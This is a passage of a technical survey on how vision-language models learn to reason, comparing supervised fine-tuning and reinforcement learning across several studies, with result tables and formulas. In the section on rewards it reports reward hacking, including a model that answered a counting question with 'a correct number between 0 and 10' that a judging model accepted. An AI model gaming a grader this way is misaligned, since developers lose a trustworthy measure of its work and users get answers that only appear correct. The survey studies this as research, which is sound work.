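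Because a bounding box is just more output text, a model can write correct coordinates and then answer from the wording of the question. Lim and colleagues' "faithful score" is the share of correct answers among rationales that GPT-4o rated highly. Computing it involves no change to the rationale or the image, so it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on either. Even the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave wrong answers with about a quarter of its highly rated rationales.

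The boxes are often inaccurate. On a held-out part of VisReason, only 34% of the trained model's boxes met the usual standard, which is that the area shared with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Feeding a crop back to the model lets the region influence the answer, but a bad box can then mislead the model at every later step. Li and colleagues note that their model cannot zoom out again to recover.

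Researchers can test whether a region matters by changing only the box that marks it. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter model on V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. The model scored 93.2% with its own boxes and 93.7% with the correct ones, while random boxes lowered its accuracy. The answers therefore depended at least partly on where the boxes were. But random boxes hurt the trained model much less than the original one. The training may have taught it to recover from bad boxes, or to rely less on boxes.

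*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) tests whether the answer depends on an object in the image by replacing the model's internal vectors for that object with a neutral average and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. A large fall shows that the model relies on its representation of the object, whether or not it wrote a bounding box for it.

### Misreading the picture and reasoning badly

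A more faithful rationale helps only if its content is right, so it matters whether models more often misread the picture or reason badly from it. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 8,230 responses from visual and reasoning benchmarks. The responses appear to come from their own model, which they trained with SFT and then RL.

| Outcome | Responses | Share of failures | Median length of reasoning (tokens) |
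|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,573 | – | 214 |
| Misread the image | 1,758 | 48.1% | 216 |
| Faulty reasoning | 724 | 19.8% | 304.5 |
| Missing knowledge | 517 | 14.1% | 281 |
| Mixed causes | 302 | 8.3% | 308 |
| Correct reasoning, wrong output | 262 | 7.2% | 244 |
| Unfinished response | 94 | 2.6% | 2,046 |

Misreading was more than twice as common as faulty reasoning. These errors usually appeared early, and the responses containing them were about as long as correct ones, so longer responses did not seem likely to help. In 7.2% of the failures, the model reasoned correctly but gave an answer that did not match its reasoning, a form of unfaithfulness that a reader can see.

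The split between perception and reasoning errors depends on the tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture does not show directly, such as the number of objects behind an obstacle, and 5% to logic. Its tasks test intuitive visual judgment, so errors in long deductions are less likely.

Training also changes the mix of errors. *ThinkWise* (2026) examined 200 failures per model and found that, after its training, the share of misreadings fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of calculation errors rose by 8.5 points and that of reasoning errors by 5.9 points. These are shares of the remaining failures, so the increases do not mean that the model became worse at reasoning.

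Studies also differ in where they draw the line between perception errors and reasoning errors. *Lost in Perception* (2026) counts identifying what a diagram shows as perception and deriving the answer from it as reasoning. One misidentified element can lead to a false explanation and then a wrong number. By this rule, a model that misreads a magnet's pole and so concludes that the magnets repel has made a perception error, even though its conclusion looks like a physics mistake.

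All of these counts rely on the written rationale to show what went wrong. If the model got its answer another way, the first error in the text may not have caused the wrong answer. Another way to check whether the rationale matters is to change the amount of reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained their model for too long, its reasoning shrank to a fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points on the visual benchmarks, but by 12.2 points on those that require more reasoning. The extra training may have done other damage, but the difference suggests that the rationale matters much more when the answer takes several steps to work out.

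## What imitation teaches and what it does not

Developers fine-tune a model on written reasoning because they want it to solve problems better, not just to sound like its teacher. Their case rests on three premises:

1. The student can learn to reproduce the training traces.
2. As its loss on them falls, its own reasoning improves.
3. The improvement carries over to new kinds of problem.

The first premise is the safest. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on program-written solutions to text questions about positions on a grid. The model then answered 99.2% of new questions of the same kind correctly. Longer and less uniform traces are harder to learn. When Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 25,000 such traces in *SFT or RL?*, the loss jumped and the model collapsed,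 so they repeated the run until the loss curve was normal. A student model can also learn to write sentences about a picture it can't see, as the text-only version of Multimodal-CoT did with the magnets.

The second premise is more doubtful, because the loss can fall as the student learns its teacher's wording without becoming more accurate. In 2025, two research groups tested this premise on the same four VLMs and got opposite results.

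### VLAA-Thinking: more examples, lower scores

Chen and colleagues wanted VLMs to learn from the text-only reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They built their dataset, VLAA-Thinking, in six steps:

1. Collect images, questions and answers from nine existing datasets.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed caption of each image. For some datasets, add other information, such as the instructions from which a computer drew the scene.
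3. Give R1 the caption and the question, and have it write its reasoning and an answer.
4. Have another model replace phrases such as "the caption says" with references to the image. Discard texts that this changes too much.
5. Have a model compare R1's answer with the known one, and keep only the matches.
6. Split the examples by keyword. Traces with words such as "wait" or "double-check" go into a set of 25,195 examples for RL, and the rest go into a set of 126,413 for SFT.

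The prompt in step 3 tells R1 to write as if it saw the image and never to mention a caption. In a published trace about a scatter plot, R1 writes "From what I can see" and reports that the red dots trend downward. In another, about colored shapes, it checks that there are "no other balls mentioned", a phrase that fits a caption but not a picture. The student therefore learns to describe what it sees by imitating text that R1 wrote from captions alone.

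The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| SFT on 25,000 traces | 21.6% |
| SFT on 55,000 traces that contain words such as "wait" | 21.3% |
| SFT on 126,000 traces | 12.7% |
| RL without SFT | 35.4% |

The other three models also got worse. Averaged over all four, scores fell by 32% of their original value with 25,000 examples and by 47% with 126,000. The models with 7 billion parameters lost about as much as the smaller ones. But HoneyBee's students kept improving up to 2.5 million examples, so a large amount of supervised data is not harmful in itself.

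### Supervised training before RL

SFT might still be worthwhile if it prepared the model for RL. Chen and colleagues tested this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common form of RL in this work. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a program gives each one a reward r. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

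Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and two of ten responses are right, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A is then +2 for each right response and −0.5 for each wrong one.

| Qwen2-VL-7B version | GRPO only | SFT on 25,000 traces, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Already tuned to follow instructions | 32.5% | 19.8% |
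| Base version, before that tuning | 30.7% | 25.7% |

The instruction-tuned model scored 28.8% before either kind of training and 9 points lower after SFT followed by GRPO. The base version lost less. Even with only 5,000 SFT examples before GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B did 13.5% worse on average than with GRPO alone.

The fine-tuned models started RL with higher rewards. After SFT on 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B began with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the original model. But the fine-tuned model finished at about 0.35, while the original reached 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that imitation limits the kinds of solution the model tries during RL.

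### Pseudo reasoning paths

Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to "pseudo reasoning paths", text that imitates the style of a strong model's reasoning without the reasoning itself. Such text is long and hesitant, with self-corrections that fix no errors. In the magnet example, it might include "Wait, let me check the left label again. Yes, it is N." This helps only if the model uses the image again as it writes. R1 had no image, so its traces contain such sentences without the check they describe.

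The idea is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak, mainly a side-by-side comparison of one response from a model trained with SFT and one from a model trained with RL. The scores are no evidence that the self-corrections in particular caused the harm. Training on the 55,000 traces with words such as "wait" did about as much harm as training on 25,000 traces without them, and training on the 126,000 traces without them did far more harm, so whatever caused most of the damage was also present in traces that the filter had classed as straightforward.

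Chen and colleagues also found that models trained only with RL began to write phrases such as "double-check" without having copied them from R1. They call these moments authentic because they arose during RL. But using such phrases more often did not correspond to higher scores, so the phrases are a poor sign of better reasoning, whether a model developed them through RL or copied them from R1.

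### Worse reasoning or unreadable answers?

Some of the drop may come from the way the tests were run. Three settings could have penalized the fine-tuned models:

- **Length.** Each response could have at most 800 new tokens. A model that has learned to write long traces may reach this limit before it answers, especially on hard problems.
- **Format.** The system prompt asked for the final answer between special markers, but the published training traces end with a plain "Answer:". A program that looks for the markers could miss a correct answer.
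- **Strict scores.** Two of the benchmarks, WeMath and DynaMath, used scores that give credit only when the model gets several related questions right. Suppose that 20% of outputs had no readable answer. Ordinary accuracy would fall to 80% of its former value, but a score that requires five right answers would fall to 0.8⁵, or 33%. The largest relative losses, up to 97.9%, were on these two benchmarks.

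Chen and colleagues did not rerun the tests with a higher limit or count the unfinished responses, so it is unknown how much of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 19.1-point drop is due to worse reasoning.

The RL results suggest that a real loss remains. The version of GRPO used here gives zero reward to a response with no readable answer, which trains the model to make its answers readable. After this training, Qwen2-VL-7B still scored only 43.7% on MathVista if it had gone through SFT first, compared with 59.6% without SFT. MathVista uses ordinary accuracy, so strict scoring can't explain the gap, though cut-off responses could explain part of it.

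### The same models with traces from their own family

*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the comparison with different traces. Two larger or newer models from the students' own family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, answered questions from 13 datasets on geometry, charts, diagrams and school science. The researchers kept only the correct responses and used about 50,000 of them for SFT. For RL, they used about 30,000 questions from the same source.

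They compared SFT with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions when the responses in the group are all right or all wrong. The scores are averages over MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and WeMath.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
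| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

SFT improved the average score of all four models. It beat GRPO by about 2 points on the three weaker models, but GRPO led by 0.6 points on the strongest. The ranking also depends on the RL method, since DAPO matched SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Unlike in VLAA-Thinking, SFT before GRPO helped in every case, although the gain fell from at least 3.3 points on the weaker models to 1.0 on the strongest.

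Answer formatting is unlikely to have caused these gains. Yu and colleagues used a language model to find the answers in the original models' responses, however they were worded. They accepted the trained models' answers only if they appeared between the answer markers, so formatting errors could only lower the trained models' scores.

They explain the weaker models' results by the lack of correct responses in RL. If every response to a question is wrong, all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from that question. Suppose that a model solves a question with probability p and writes G responses. The chance of getting at least one right and one wrong response is

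1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The experiments used ten responses per question. If each response independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 97% when p = 0.30, but only 18% when p = 0.02. A written solution gives the student model something to learn from even on questions it would never have solved itself.

### Two thousand examples against twenty thousand

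Yu and colleagues also found that SFT on 2,000 examples gave about the same accuracy as GRPO on 20,000. SFT was more accurate than GRPO when both used 1,000 to 5,000 examples. Beyond 10,000, GRPO kept improving while SFT leveled off or declined slightly.

The comparison is by number of examples, but an SFT example contains much more information than an RL example. It includes a full solution, which a teacher model with up to 32 billion parameters had to write and which had to pass a filter, whereas an RL example includes only the final answer. The result is therefore most useful to a developer who has few questions but a good teacher model.

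The leveling off is also less informative than it looks. The researchers made 10 passes through the smaller SFT sets but only 6 through the set of 10,000 and 3 through the set of 20,000, so the student saw between 50,000 and 60,000 examples, counting repeats, at each size from 5,000 upward. More questions might have helped if the training had also been longer.

### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

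RL can also fail, through what Yu and colleagues call "deceptive rewards". They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, using a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The reward on the training questions rose steadily, but accuracy on MathVerse and WeMath rose at first, then leveled off and finally fell. Starting with SFT reduced the problem, giving lower training rewards but better test results.

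The researchers call this reward hacking, which usually means a model collects rewards without doing what the developer wanted. Ordinary overfitting explains the curves just as well. The model may have learned to answer the training questions correctly in ways that did not help on other questions.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two VLMs from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes clear cases of reward hacking. In a pilot experiment, a model learned to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model that judged the answers accepted this.

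### Which differences explain the contradiction?

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| Possible cause | VLAA-Thinking | Traces from the Qwen family |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the traces | R1 with captions for about 63%, and data from LLaVA-CoT for the rest | Qwen2.5-VL models with the images |
| Distance from the student's own writing | Probably large | Small |
| Student models | Qwen2-VL 2B and 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B | The same four |
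| Subjects in the SFT data | About 20% from mathematics datasets | Mainly geometry, charts, diagrams and science |
| Tests | Six benchmarks, two with strict scores | Four benchmarks |

Both studies trained the same student models, so model strength can't explain why SFT lowered scores in one and raised them in the other. Yu and colleagues do, however, isolate how model strength affects whether SFT or RL works better.

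The choice of benchmarks explains why Qwen2.5-VL-3B starts at 31.8% in one study and 41.5% in the other. Its starting score on WeMath is 22.9% with strict scoring in the first study and 52.6% in the second, while its starting scores on the three other shared benchmarks differ by at most two points. Benchmark choice does not explain why SFT had opposite effects, because the effects differ even on the same benchmark. On MathVista, SFT before GRPO lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 15.9 points in the first study and raised it by 6.8 in the second.

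This leaves the traces and the subjects they cover as the most likely cause. Chen and colleagues may have increased the distance when they chose their 25,000 examples. They took those with the highest *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, because they thought harder examples would teach more. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2 and a loss of 2.3 gives 10. The students therefore trained on the traces least like their own writing. The selection can't be the whole explanation, since the full set did even more harm.

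Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the distance directly, but only on general visual ability. They compared a model fine-tuned on traces from the Qwen family with one fine-tuned on traces from an outside source. The outside traces lowered scores more on three benchmarks of general image understanding. They report no such comparison for mathematical accuracy, where the contradiction lies.

A text-only experiment suggests that distance can do harm even when the teacher can read the problems in full. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's solutions to about 1,000 hard mathematics problems. The model's average score on competition problems fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. However, the training set was small and training ran for up to 30 passes, so overfitting is another possible cause.

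VLAA-Thinking therefore does not separate the effect of captions from the effect of distance. Researchers could do so by collecting answers to the same questions from R1 given captions, a non-Qwen VLM given the images, and a Qwen VLM given the images. They could then train a copy of the same student on each set of answers and test each copy with a generous length limit.

### New rules and new appearances

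The third premise requires the model to improve on problems that differ from the training data in more than their wording. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tests this with two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a model must combine the values of four playing cards into a target number. In V-IRL, it must follow directions through real streets. Each task has versions that change the rules, such as the values of the face cards, and versions that change what the model sees, such as the color of the cards.

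RL improved performance on the training version and on versions with changed rules or appearance, while SFT improved it only on the training version. RL on GeneralPoints also made the model better at recognizing the cards, although the reward depended only on the outcome.

The RL runs started from a model that had already gone through SFT. Without SFT, the model's output format was too unstable for RL to work. The experiment therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT alone, although the title suggests a choice between the two methods. The experiment is good evidence that imitating solutions under one rule does not teach a model to apply another, but it does not show that RL can replace SFT.

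### Two skills at once

A new problem may also require a combination of skills that the model has learned separately. Li and colleagues built the benchmark ComPABench to test whether models can combine them. One skill is adding up the areas of several shapes, and the other is finding the shape nearest to a given one on a grid. The combined question asks for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbor.

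They trained Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 examples of each skill and none that combined the skills. A program wrote the rationales for SFT, with a formula for each area question and a list of distances for each position question. RL used only the final answers and the required format. Each task had one version with images and one that described the shapes in words. The table shows accuracy on the combined questions.

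| Training | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| SFT | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| RL | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |
| SFT and RL | – | – | 2.6% | 1.0% |

In the text version, the models did very well on each skill after SFT but almost completely lost the ability to combine them. Li and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. A simpler possibility is that the models learned two fixed templates and used one of them for every question, so they might compute a correct distance or a correct area, but never both. RL on the same questions had the opposite effect, so the questions did not cause the loss.

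The poor results from combining SFT and RL are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues divided the training steps equally between the two. The combined model therefore had less RL than the model trained with RL alone, which they mention as a likely reason for its poor results.

The benchmark also has versions with a changed goal, where the model must find the largest area instead of the total, or the farthest shape instead of the nearest. After SFT on images, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.8% on the largest area, compared with 95.8% after RL. But on the farthest shape, the SFT model scored 74.2%, compared with 44.0% after RL. The training rationales for the nearest shape list the distances to the others, so a model can find the farthest one by changing only the last step. Imitation can thus carry over to a new problem when the steps the student copied are also right for that problem.

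RL did not solve the visual version either. With images, the larger model answered 74.6% of the area questions and 83.2% of the position questions correctly after RL. If errors on the two skills were independent and nothing else went wrong, it would answer about 62% of the combined questions correctly, but it answered only half that share. Li and colleagues raised accuracy on the combined questions to 52.8% by requiring the model to describe the image before reasoning and by rewarding correct intermediate results. The description alone lowered accuracy to 28.0%, while the intermediate rewards alone raised it to 39.6%.

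Skills learned from text also failed to carry over to images. After SFT on text, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on position questions written in words but 4.2% on similar questions with an image. RL on text gave only 5.2% with images.

ComPABench uses simple computer-drawn shapes, and its rationales are much more uniform than those a human or a large model would write. Its results show what can go wrong when the training text has only two patterns, but SFT on more varied traces might not fail as badly.

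### Transfer after training on varied traces

Yu and colleagues, whose traces came from 13 datasets, got much better results. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image questions also improved its scores on three text-only benchmarks, including MATH-500. GRPO without SFT scored slightly lower on those benchmarks, and SFT followed by GRPO matched or exceeded SFT alone. This is evidence that SFT teaches more than memorization, although both the training data and the text benchmarks include mathematics.

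Training had mixed effects on five visual benchmarks that require little reasoning. Qwen2-VL-7B's average rose from 64.5% to 66.4% after SFT, but its score on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, fell from 69.9% to 62.6%. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost 1.8 to 3.5 points on average after every form of training, including RL alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that neither SFT nor RL is clearly better at preserving general visual ability.

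As the blank-image tests showed, higher scores after SFT can also come with less dependence on the image.

### Supervised training as preparation for RL

Developers of large VLMs have mostly settled on a limited role for SFT. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes it as a stage between pretraining and RL, meant to teach the model a way of thinking and answering that RL can then improve. The developers do not expect SFT to add knowledge.

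To serve this aim, the developers skip the usual SFT stage on short rationales and train on long traces with reflection, backtracking and checks. They remove questions that are too easy or too hard for their pretrained model, along with traces that mix languages or are repetitive. For questions with a definite answer, they put special markers around the final result so that the reward program can find it. They also include long text-only solutions to preserve the model's language ability.

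After a round of RL, the developers also add some of the model's best new responses to the SFT data and fine-tune on the larger set before the next round. The model then imitates some of its own text, as in self-training.

According to the GLM report, RL still worked after SFT on noisy traces with formatting errors and repetition, but clean traces made it more stable and gave better final results. That seems to conflict with VLAA-Thinking, where RL never repaired the damage from SFT. One difference is that GLM's SFT stage starts from a newly pretrained base model. Qwen2-VL's base version also suffered much less from SFT than the instruction-tuned one. Training on traces from another source can do more harm to a model that can already reason and follow instructions.

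### Copying the steps but not the thinking

Several newer methods keep the expert's solution but no longer require the student to copy it token by token. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (SRL), the method of Deng and colleagues, divides an expert solution into steps. For each training example, the student receives the problem and the expert's steps so far. It writes its own private reasoning and then the next step. Only the step counts toward the reward, which measures how closely it matches the expert's:

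R = 2M/T

Here M is the number of matching elements in the two texts, and T is the total number of elements in both. If the expert's step has ten elements, the student's has eight, and six match in order, R is 12/18, or 0.67. The student can therefore get partial rewards on a problem it can't yet solve, while ordinary RL would give it no reward. A step in the wrong format gets −1.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the same hard problems as before and tested on competition mathematics.

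| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on R1's reasoning | 16.6% |
| SFT on R1's short solutions | 16.3% |
| RL on final answers | 24.5% |
| SFT on short solutions, then RL | 17.4% |
| SRL | 27.6% |
| SRL, then RL | 28.3% |

SRL's reported average is 27.6%, but its individual scores average 26.9%, so its advantage over the original model is between 2.3 and 3.0 points. Much of that advantage depends on a filter that drops examples where all the student's attempts get similar rewards. Without the filter, SRL scored 24.7%, about the same as the original model. The difference between SRL and SFT is much larger, and it is more convincing because both methods used solutions from the same source.

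Like ROUGE-L, the reward can be high for a step even when one decisive word is wrong, and it may be low for a correct step in different words. Deng and colleagues tested SRL only on text, in mathematics and software engineering.

### Imitating less as the student improves

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, adjust the influence of the expert's solution to the student's ability. The student attempts a problem several times, and ζ is the share of attempts that succeed. The expert's solution gets the weight

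W = W_min + (1 − ζ) · (W_max − W_min)

The method adds the student's own correct solutions to the training data, each with a fixed weight, and then rescales all the weights for a problem so that they add up to 1. In a made-up example, W_min is 0.5, W_max is 2 and each student solution has a weight of 1. If one of four attempts succeeds, the expert's solution gets 62% of the total weight. If three succeed, it gets 23%. If none succeeds, the expert's solution is the only one available and gets all the weight.

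RASFT also multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the student gives that token. In ordinary SFT, the push toward a target token is proportional to 1 − p, so the least expected tokens get the strongest push. With the extra factor, the push is proportional to p(1 − p). This reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a token with p = 0.01, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with p = 0.5.

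This factor lets the student ignore much of the expert's unfamiliar wording, but in a visual problem it could also suppress the most important correction. If the student misreads a pole and gives the correct word "south" a probability of 1%, the method treats that word like an unusual turn of phrase and largely ignores it.

On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.48% after ordinary SFT and 27.72% after RASFT. Most of the gain comes from the token factor introduced by an earlier method, DFT, which averaged 24.19% on its own. Without this factor, the rest of RASFT raised the ordinary SFT score only to 14.38%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, RASFT's lead over DFT shrank to 0.27 points. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, RASFT averaged 23.47% and GRPO 20.25%. All these tests were text-only and covered mathematics and programming.

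### Rationales as temporary hints

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, go further and never train the student on the reference rationale at all. Their method, RGPO, which they released in October 2026, uses it as a hint:

1. The student attempts each problem without help, and ordinary RL trains it on these attempts.
2. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data shows the first part of the rationale in a second prompt. The hint grows after each further failure and shrinks after a success.
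3. The student writes new solutions with the hint. The method keeps one only if it earns a higher reward than all the attempts without help.
4. SFT trains the student to produce the solutions it keeps from the original problem, without the hint.

STaR gave the answer itself as a hint, while RGPO starts with only part of the reasoning. A complete rationale often contains the answer, and when Phan and colleagues always showed the whole rationale, the student quickly learned to answer in a few tokens. Its training reward was high, but it did poorly on new problems without hints.

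The hints help if they make success more likely. Suppose a student solves a problem 1% of the time without help and 30% of the time with a hint. Eight attempts without help have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Four attempts without help and four with the hint have a 77% chance.

A simulation shows how RGPO handles errors in the rationales. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions of eight possible types, and the rationales were always wrong about three of the types. A model trained directly on these rationales solved 12.8% of new hard problems, close to the roughly 15%, or (5/8)⁴, expected if it had learned the other five types perfectly. GRPO without hints solved none, because it almost never found a correct solution to learn from. RGPO solved 99.5%, although it kept only about seven hinted solutions per run. Without the rule that a hinted solution must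 earn a higher reward, RGPO did about as badly as direct imitation.

The simulation favors RGPO because its rewards are exact and the same few decisions occur in many problems. With real images, the rule would also keep solutions that reach the right answer despite a misreading.

RGPO is the only one of these three methods whose developers also tested it on VLMs. On Qwen2-VL-2B, RGPO with GRPO as its RL component reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in about a third of the training steps, then improved further. The next table shows results for Qwen2-VL-7B on the mathematical part of MathVista.

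| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.11% |
| SFT on text rationales | 64.07% |
| SFT on rationales with bounding boxes | 65.56% |
| RGPO | 73.65% |

RGPO's 8-point lead over the better SFT result includes the effect of RL, so it does not measure the value of the hints alone. The table also shows that ordinary imitation raised the same model's accuracy by 23 points, further evidence that the losses in VLAA-Thinking are not typical of SFT on written reasoning.
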